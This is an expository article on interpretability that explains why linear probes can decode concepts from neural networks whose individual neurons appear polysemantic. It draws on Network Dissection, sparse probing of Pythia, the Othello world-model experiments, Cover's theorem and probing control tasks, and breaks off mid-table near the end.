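# Why Linear Probes Can Read Concepts from Neural Networks Whose Single Neurons Look Disordered

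## Neurons, directions and linear probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the weights that connect one layer to the next, but nobody decides beforehand what the numbers in the middle should stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Individual numbers usually look disordered. One may be equally high for pictures of cats and pictures of cars, for example. Yet a weighted sum of many of them often follows a clear concept, such as whether a film review is favourable or whose piece occupies a square on a game board. "Concept" here means any property of the input, which many papers call a "feature".

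### The numbers inside a layer

A layer's activation vector, written h, is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input. These vectors are long. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) used vectors of 4,096 numbers from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B.

A typical layer computes each of its numbers in two steps. It multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds them up, which gives the preactivation. Then it applies a nonlinearity, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the value of one neuron, so a neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector after the nonlinearity. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

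Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have a residual stream. This is a vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to, so that x becomes x + r(x). The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the strict sense, because no nonlinearity acts on them one by one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain that applying a nonlinearity to each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, or "privileged". Where the architecture does not single out the axes, there is no reason to expect concepts to lie along them.

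A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activation vectors. Projecting an activation vector onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the direction's length, which gives a single number. Reading one neuron is the special case where the direction has a 1 for that neuron and a 0 for all the others.

### What a linear probe measures

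A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant, w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w holds one weight per coordinate of h. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied linear probes to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison fits because probing leaves the network's weights unchanged. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activation vectors, and looks for the w and b that best predict the labels.

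The definition of "best" depends on the concept. For a choice among several classes, Alain and Bengio used one weighted sum per class, converted the sums into probabilities, and minimised cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. For a numerical concept such as a year of birth, the usual choice is least squares, which minimises the sum of (w·h + b − y)² over all examples, where y is the true value. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ|w|² on large weights. Without this penalty, a chance correlation with the label can produce a very large weight along a direction in which the activation vectors barely vary.

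A probe with thousands of weights can also fit patterns that occur in its training examples only by chance. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore fit the probe on some of the labelled examples and report its held-out accuracy, the fraction of the remaining examples it classifies correctly. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that their probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% after the last residual block.

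A probe's accuracy on held-out data has to be compared with a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that whether a score of 87.8 is high depends on the comparison, which could be always guessing the most common label, a probe on an untrained network, or a control task whose random labels can only be memorised. One reason to use a linear probe is that it has little power to work out the concept itself. For the same reason, its failure does not prove that the information is absent. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person on the savannah could recognise the lion in time only from the photograph.

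### Three neurons and three concepts

A network small enough to work through by hand can have disordered neurons and perfect probes at once. Let its inputs be sentences. Let a be 1 if the sentence is in French and 0 if it is in English, let b be 1 if it is a question, and let c be 1 if it mentions money. (This b is a concept. The constant in the probe formula is zero for the moment.) The three neurons fire as n1 = a + b − c, n2 = a − b + c and n3 = −a + b + c. Eight kinds of sentence are possible:

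| a (French) | b (question) | c (money) | n1 | n2 | n3 | (n1 + n2)/2 | The same, with negative neuron values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

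Neuron n1 looks disordered when studied alone. It has the value 1 for a French statement not about money, an English question not about money, and a French question about money. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts. The best cut-off on any one of the three neurons correctly separates French from English in only six of the eight cases.

Adding n1 and n2, however, cancels the b and c terms and leaves 2a. So a = (n1 + n2)/2, and likewise b = (n1 + n3)/2 and c = (n2 + n3)/2. Each of these formulas is a linear probe. The one for French has the weights (½, ½, 0) and is right in all eight cases.

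The two descriptions are consistent because both are of the same eight vectors. Switching a sentence to French adds (1, 1, −1) to the activation vector, whether or not the sentence is a question or mentions money. Making it a question adds (1, −1, 1), and mentioning money adds (−1, 1, 1). Each concept has its own direction, but none of these directions lines up with a single neuron. This misalignment makes the neurons look disordered even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Networks may also use superposition, which means storing more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons too, but Bereska and Gavves list misalignment as a separate possible cause.

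### Two questions, kept apart

The arithmetic shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not why training would produce it.

We still need to explain why a concept adds roughly the same vector whatever else is present, since it need not. Suppose one neuron fires when exactly one of the concepts a and b is present, and another fires whenever b is present. Turning a on then raises the first neuron when b is absent and lowers it when b is present. The value of a can still be worked out exactly from the two neurons, but not by comparing a weighted sum of them with a cut-off, as a linear probe does. A network could in principle store every concept this way, and linear probes would then fail on all of them.

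The other question is why the added vector is not aligned with a single neuron. A linear probe would work exactly as well on a network with n1 = a, n2 = b and n3 = c as on the slanted one, and a person could read that network without a probe. The lack of alignment is much more puzzling for neurons than for the residual stream, because the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes special and one might have expected concepts to align with them.

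An answer to one question may not answer the other. Explaining why concepts have constant vectors does not by itself explain why those vectors are slanted. A shortage of neurons might explain the slant, but not, by itself, why the vectors stay constant across contexts.

### Three claims under one word

When researchers call a representation linear, they may mean different things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

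- **Shared direction.** The changes that a concept makes all point the same way, so that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept's value, for instance whether the next word will be French or English.
- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to the activation vector changes the concept in the output, say from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

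In the three-neuron network, each concept's changes share a direction and a probe can measure them, but the probe's weights point in a different direction from the vector the concept adds. French adds (1, 1, −1), while its probe has the weights (½, ½, 0), about 35 degrees away. If someone tries to make a sentence French by adding (1, 1, 0), which follows the probe's weights, the reading for French rises by 1 as intended, but the readings for "question" and "money" each rise by ½. The opposite mistake is to use French's own vector as the probe. The dot product of the activation vector with (1, 1, −1) is 3a − b − c, where a is the amount of French and b and c are the amounts of the other two concepts. This leakage from other concepts into the reading is called interference.

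*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines two terms that capture this difference. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's value. *Linear accessibility* means that for every concept, some probe vector recovers the value to within a small error. For this, each probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the vectors of all the *other* concepts, but the concept vectors need not be at right angles to one another. The probe vector (½, ½, 0) is exactly at right angles to the other concepts' vectors.

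*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and argues that a concept's displacement and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we rescale n1 so that its values are ten times as large, the French displacement becomes (10, 1, −1), but the probe must become (1/20, ½, 0) to give the same reading. The angle between them grows from 35 degrees to about 79. Nothing about French has changed, so the angle between a probe and a concept vector is by itself weak evidence about the concept. Park and colleagues show that a suitable inner product, a different rule for measuring angles and lengths, can unify the reading and adding vectors at a language model's last layer.

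A probe can also classify a concept correctly when the concept does not shift the neurons' values in the same direction in every context. The table's last column shows what happens to the French probe if the neurons pass through a ReLU. The readings are no longer exact, but every French sentence still scores 1 and every English one 0.5 or less, so a probe with the constant −0.75 sorts all eight correctly. However, switching to French now adds (1, 1, 0) to a plain statement and (1, 0, −1) to a question. The cosine similarity of those two changes is only 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The similarity between the changes that one concept makes in two contexts is called parallelism.

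### Readable is not the same as used

Whether intervention works depends on what the later layers do, which cannot be determined from the activation vectors or the probe. Suppose that the next layer of the original three-neuron network (without the ReLU) receives only the sum n2 + n3. That sum equals 2c, so the output depends only on money. A probe can still read French perfectly from the neurons, but adding (1, 1, −1) to their activations does not change n2 + n3, so the output stays the same.

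Belinkov attributes the problem to the procedure itself, because the probe is fitted after training, in a separate step that doesn't involve the network's own task. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore distinguish the *formation* of a representation, which probes can show, from its *use*, which requires an intervention to establish. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found a least-squares probe that read people's birth years well, but changing the activations along its direction barely changed the model's answer.

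### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Smith (2024) pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the name covers two quite different claims. The strong form is that networks use directions to represent all their concepts, and the weak form is that they use directions to represent some of them. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding directions for some concepts, however many, doesn't show how the network represents the rest.

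One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and the weak form is so loose that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. They want researchers to state the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and whether the claim concerns formation or use. By that standard, a good probe for birth years at the eighth layer of Llama-2-7B is evidence that birth year is linearly readable at that layer, for people like those in the sample. Other layers and concepts need their own tests.

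## What experiments find in single neurons and in directions

Early experiments on image classifiers gave conflicting evidence about whether single neurons are special. Later experiments on language models found some neurons that respond to many different concepts and others that respond almost exclusively to one. Linear probes on whole activation vectors have a better record, but a much-discussed failure, in a network trained on the board game Othello, depended on how the researchers had labelled the board.

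### Neurons against random directions

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the images that give it the highest values and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single neurons and then for random directions, ranking held-out images by their projection onto a random vector. They used AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that single neurons have no special status in it.

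This test is easy to pass. Similar images tend to produce similar activation vectors, so the images whose vectors lie farthest along almost any direction will resemble one another, and a viewer can usually describe what they share. Szegedy and colleagues relied on visual inspection and did not count how often it succeeded.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well units matched concepts instead of relying on a person to judge the images. They combined several image collections in which people had marked where each concept appears, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. The networks were convolutional, so each unit applied the same weights at every position in the image and produced a coarse map of values instead of one number. For each unit, they marked the positions where its value was in its own top 0.5% and compared that area with the area labelled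 as a concept, such as "lamp". The score was the area covered by both regions divided by the area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

They then took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied their activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q. Each coordinate of the rotated vector is a mixture of all the original units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls. The longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in a second network.

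A rotation destroys no information, and the network's output stays exactly the same if the next layer first undoes it. Rotating a linear probe's weights along with the activation vector also leaves its reading unchanged: (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The experiment therefore has no bearing on why concepts are linearly readable. It does count against Szegedy and colleagues on alignment, because the units in this layer match recognisable concepts far more often than random directions do.

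A labeled unit may still respond to several concepts, because a score of 0.04 is a low threshold. When a unit passed it for more than one concept, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match. They also asked people to judge the automatic labels for units that already had an agreed human interpretation. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

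O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, found that most of the neurons they analysed near the end of Inception V3, another image classifier, were mixed to some extent. One responded strongly to both apples and sports. The researchers took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by the distance between their 2,048-entry activation vectors, and averaged each group to get a direction. The images with the largest projections onto one direction showed apples, and those with the largest projections onto the other showed sports scenes. In a test of directions derived from the layer's first eight neurons, eight participants always correctly picked out the image that belonged to a different direction. The sample is small, but the procedure shows that a neuron can be mixed even when the activation vector it belongs to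 separates the concepts.

Another neuron in the same layer responded to underwater scenes and to scuba divers. The procedure found one concept or two, depending on how finely O'Mahony and colleagues set it to divide the images, so any count of mixed neurons depends on such choices.

### How many neurons a probe needs

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) treated the difference between mixed and clean neurons as a matter of degree. They fitted linear probes that could give a nonzero weight to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe succeeds only if a single neuron's activation varies with the concept. As k grows, the probe approaches an ordinary one on the full vector. They tested more than 100 concepts on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every set of k neurons is impractical, so for most comparisons they started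 with 256 neurons and repeatedly refitted the probe, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights.

The most mixed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe were in early layers. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "social security" is two tokens whose joint meaning differs from their separate ones. For 21 such phrases, they found many neurons that distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from other combinations of its words. But on a broader sample of text, the same neurons also fired for a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

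For "social security" they picked three such neurons from one layer. Each fired for the phrase and for many other inputs, some of which activated it more strongly. But those other inputs differed from neuron to neuron, so only "social security" made all three fire together. Their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. The unwanted terms don't cancel exactly, as they did in the French-and-questions example, but they rarely add up on the same input.

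The same experiments show that a neuron's top examples can be a misleading guide to what it responds to. When Gurnee and colleagues ran 10 billion tokens through the smallest model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one neuron in an early layer came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would think the neuron responds to little else, but it also fires for "prime factors" and many other phrases.

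In the middle layers, by contrast, one neuron fired almost only on French text, and another fired on the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. To check whether the models relied on such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed them at zero and measured the change in the loss, the penalty for poor next-token predictions. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 0.2%. A single neuron may matter less in the larger model because it has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one.

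Even the French neuron is not perfectly specific to French text, since it also fires on French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot rule out that it responds to a second, very rare concept, because a random sample of text would probably not include that concept.

The number of neurons needed to read a concept varied with the concept and the size of the model. Programming languages and facts about people became readable from fewer neurons as the models grew. Size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Some very simple properties of the text were readable from the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model can split a broad concept into narrower ones. For example, it may have separate neurons for capitals used in abbreviations, in code constants and for emphasis in online posts, so a probe for words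 in capitals would need all of these neurons rather than one.

So a large k does not prove that the neurons are mixed. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons because one responds only to "living", another to "female" and another to "soccer". A mixed neuron can also look clean. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random comparison examples to affect the score.

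### Concepts that nobody labelled in training

Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to whole activation vectors and found that accuracy increased with depth. Part of that trend follows from the design of an image classifier. Its final layer is a linear classifier, so training has to make the image classes linearly separable by that point. Probing for concepts that the network was not trained to predict is a stronger test of whether it represents concepts linearly.

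Probes can read many concepts from language models, even though the models' basic training task is only to predict the next token. In a study listed in a survey by Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from Llama 2 and Pythia models. The probes improved through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. The models were not explicitly trained to label locations or dates, but the names of places and books occur in the training text alongside clues to where and when they belong. Such results still need controls for memorisation.

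### The Othello network

A board game is a cleaner test because its rules determine the right answer for every square. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so the player who first placed a disc on a square may not be the one who holds it later.

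Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "A4", and the training data contained no board or rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the performance.

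Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network, where they got at least 27% wrong. Nonlinear probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. On the untrained network their error rate stayed at about 25%, so the probes' extra power alone can't explain the improvement. They concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

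Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their linear probes now reached an accuracy of 99.6%:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Accuracy at the best layer |
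|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m × t is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Because the product is +1 when m and t agree and −1 when they differ, no cut-off on a weighted sum of m and t can sort all four combinations by colour. A linear probe therefore cannot extract the colour from a network that stores m and t as two directions, but a nonlinear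 probe can, because it can multiply them.

The linear probes' error rate fits this account. Li and colleagues note that always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so about 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that classified every empty square correctly but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on about half of the occupied squares, or 23.5% of all squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong on 20% to 23%.

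The relative labels also suit the task of predicting moves better than black and white, the natural labels for people looking at a board. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use the same procedure to find legal moves whoever's turn it is.

If researchers may redefine a concept until a linear probe succeeds, however, the claim that concepts are linear becomes hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues themselves illustrate how loose the idea can be with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. Researchers therefore need a further test to show that the network uses the chosen concept.

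### Changing the board inside the network

Both Othello teams ran such a test. They altered the activation vectors so that a probe would read a board with one square changed, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the changed board. If that board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Without any alteration to the vectors, the predictions still fitted the original board, which gave about 2.7 errors per position when scored against the changed one.

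Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to alter the vectors. They repeatedly nudged each vector in whatever way most improved the probe's score for the desired board, starting at a middle layer and continuing to the last. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because those positions cannot have appeared in training.

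To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Any disturbance to other concepts, as in the three-neuron example, was evidently too small to change many moves.

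The alteration had little effect on the predictions unless it covered more than a few layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use unaltered information from earlier ones, or may undo the change.

They also found an unexpected direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Linear probes read it well from the middle layers onwards. Subtracting that direction for a flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than changing the disc's owner directly.

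The board directions do not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed these late-game predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the alteration. The network may therefore use more than one method at once.

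### Neurons, sparse-autoencoder units and the whole vector

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders to look for concepts at a level between the single neuron and the full vector. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to turn each activation vector into a longer list of numbers, many of them zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a unit, will correspond to a single concept.

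In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the three options on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They generated sentences from a set of grammar rules, so they knew the exact value of four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Ordinary linear probes on the whole activation vector identified each concept almost perfectly. Each probe performed at chance on the other concepts, which indicates that it had not picked up something the concepts shared.

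In Gemma, probes limited to k entries levelled off at around ten entries on most kinds of sparse autoencoder, and recovered most of the performance of the full-vector probe. Probes on the original coordinates needed more entries. The simplest kind of autoencoder, which encourages zeros by penalising the sum of the entries, gave no advantage over the original coordinates, and its probes were still improving at 50 entries. In Pythia the original coordinates did relatively better, perhaps because its vectors are shorter and ten entries are a larger share of them.

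Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the residual stream, so the comparison provides little evidence about the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues tested. It does show that even units trained to be sparse seldom match concepts one to one. Most of these units responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over several units. This is a different kind of disorder from a neuron responding to both apples and sports. The comparison covered only four simple concepts in artificial sentences, and representing concepts in ordinary text might take more units.

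The contrast between disordered neurons and orderly directions is therefore overstated. An explanation of why concepts are not aligned with neurons has to allow for both the nearly dedicated French neuron and the shared "social security" neurons in the same family of models. Linear probes on the same Othello vectors reached 75% accuracy for one description of the board and over 99% for another, so a theory of why concepts are linearly readable also has to predict which ones will be.

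## The view that linear decoding comes cheaply in high dimensions

Perhaps the success of linear probes needs no special explanation. Activation vectors often have thousands of coordinates, and in that many dimensions a weighted sum can divide a set of points in almost any way. A probe might then read "French" from a network whose activations were not organised by language. The strongest version of this view holds that the disorder of single neurons makes this reading possible.

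### How many labellings a probe can fit

Take N activation vectors with d coordinates each, and give every vector a yes or a no. There are 2^N ways to do this. A linear probe can reproduce a labelling exactly if a flat boundary, or hyperplane, has all the yes vectors on one side and all the no vectors on the other. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane through the origin can separate this many labellings:

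2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The vectors must be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent.

If N is at most d, the bracket equals 2^(N−1), so the probe can fit all 2^N labellings. If N is 2d, the bracket contains the first half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients, so the probe can fit exactly half of them. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) therefore puts the capacity of a boundary with d adjustable numbers at 2d points.

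In the Othello network, for example, m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is) are each +1 or −1, which gives four combinations. The probe's constant counts as a third coordinate that always equals 1, so N = 4 and d = 3. By the formula, a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the disc's colour, m × t, and its reverse.

With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-2-7B, and no constant, the theorem gives these shares:

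| Number of labelled vectors | Share of labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | all |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | less than 1 in 10^70 |

So a researcher could label 4,000 sentences by coin toss and still find a probe that matches every label.

### Why mixed neurons help a linear reader

Many neurons do not by themselves put the vectors in general position. If 4,096 neurons each compute a weighted sum of m and t, the four Othello combinations still lie in a plane, and the disc's colour remains unreadable. A nonlinearity can lift them out of it. Add one neuron that computes ReLU(m + t), which is 2 when m and t are both +1 and 0 otherwise. Then, in all four cases,

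m × t = 2·ReLU(m + t) − m − t − 1

and a linear probe can read the colour. Nobody has to design this neuron. Any ReLU neuron with nonzero weights on both m and t will do, provided that it is active for some of the four combinations and silent for others. A large layer with random weights is almost certain to contain one. This is random expansion: a fixed, random, nonlinear layer spreads tangled classes over more dimensions until a hyperplane can separate them.

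Engineers have long used this idea in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network unchanged and train only a readout on top of it. They have applied the method to speech recognition, language modelling and time-series prediction. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) links its experiments to this method.

Neuroscientists make a similar argument about the brain, where they call a neuron's response to combinations of variables mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), and Stefano Fusi with others, argue that such neurons help the downstream neurons that read from them. A downstream neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear probe does. If every input neuron responded to m alone or to t alone, the downstream neuron could not single out the cases where the two agree. Nonlinear mixtures make that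 possible, and other downstream neurons can draw different combinations from the same population. A population with one variable per neuron would be easier to describe but would support fewer linear readouts.

The argument applies only to nonlinear mixtures. Without a ReLU, the mixed neurons in the French-and-questions network let a linear probe read nothing that it couldn't read from three clean neurons.

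Mixing may also protect information from noise. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) examines dropout, a training method that switches off a randomly chosen share D of the neurons. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that a code with no redundancy keeps a fraction (1 − D)^L of its capacity after L such layers, whereas an error-correcting code keeps 1 − D. With D = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33% against 80%. Error correction requires the network to spread each input over several neurons, which discourages a code of one concept per neuron. They also prove that, for some tasks, every decoder that runs in a reasonable time almost always fails on the most compact code, so mixing can make a code harder to read as well as easier.

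The number of dimensions that random expansion needs also grows quickly with the number of concepts. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 combinations, so a layer of 4,096 neurons can at best make every labelling of those combinations readable. With thirteen concepts there are 8,192 combinations, and half of the labellings are unreadable. With fourteen, almost all are. Text varies in far more than fourteen ways, so a labelling chosen at random from all possible ones would almost certainly be unreadable. The Othello results are consistent with this limit. Linear probes read "mine" and "yours" far better than black and white from the same vectors, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference.

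### New examples and random labels

Cover's theorem concerns only the points used to fit the probe. If the labels come from a coin toss, the label of a new sentence is unrelated to the fitted examples, so the probe's expected accuracy on it is 50% in any number of dimensions. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a blog post on pattern recognition, raises the related objection that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, which they never are in practice. Similar inputs usually share a label, which is why a probe can generalise.

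Held-out accuracy is therefore good protection against memorised examples, but not against memorised words, because the same words recur in the test sentences. A probe can learn from its training sentences that "the" is a determiner and be right about "the" in every test sentence, even if the network represents no grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 39,832 training sentences in which people had marked each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Run" might always be an adjective, for example. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task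 minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random tag for each word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on meaningless labels gives the deflationary view considerable support, because it was measured on held-out sentences. But when Hewitt and Liang forced all 45 tag scores to depend on the same ten directions, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on real parts of speech, compared with 7.2 points on the random tags. A probe evidently does not need a separate weight for every dimension and tag to read parts of speech from ELMo.

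The margin was much smaller for another concept, the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The simplest probe, which multiplies pairs of activation vectors through one weight matrix, scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on a random rule. A probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random rule (93.0%) than on the real links (92.3%).

The control task differs from real part-of-speech tagging, so we can't conclude that memorising accounts for 71.2 of the linear probe's 97.2 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but has a single fixed tag in the control task. Pure memorising is therefore ideal for the control task but not for tagging real parts of speech.

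Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a network's activation vectors can still carry the information needed to learn random labels. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this, since the same kind of linear probe scores 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer but only 65.2% at its second, where individual words are harder to recognise.

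Researchers now adapt control tasks to the specific shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

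An even stricter test would hold out combinations of concepts, for example by fitting a probe for French on statements and testing it on questions. If a random expansion gave every combination its own independent direction, the probe could fit the statements perfectly but would do no better than chance on the questions. To succeed, it would need the representation of French to be at least partly consistent across statements and questions, which Cover's theorem does not guarantee.

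### Probes on networks that nobody trained

Another kind of baseline replaces the trained network with a random one, rather than replacing the labels as a control task does. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running vector. They compared LSTMs trained on up to 63 million sentences with untrained ones, whose word vectors were also untrained. They probed for parts of speech and for 1,327 finer tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. Their probes had a hidden layer, so the scores are not strictly evidence about linear decoding.

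| Tagging accuracy | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech: each word's most common tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
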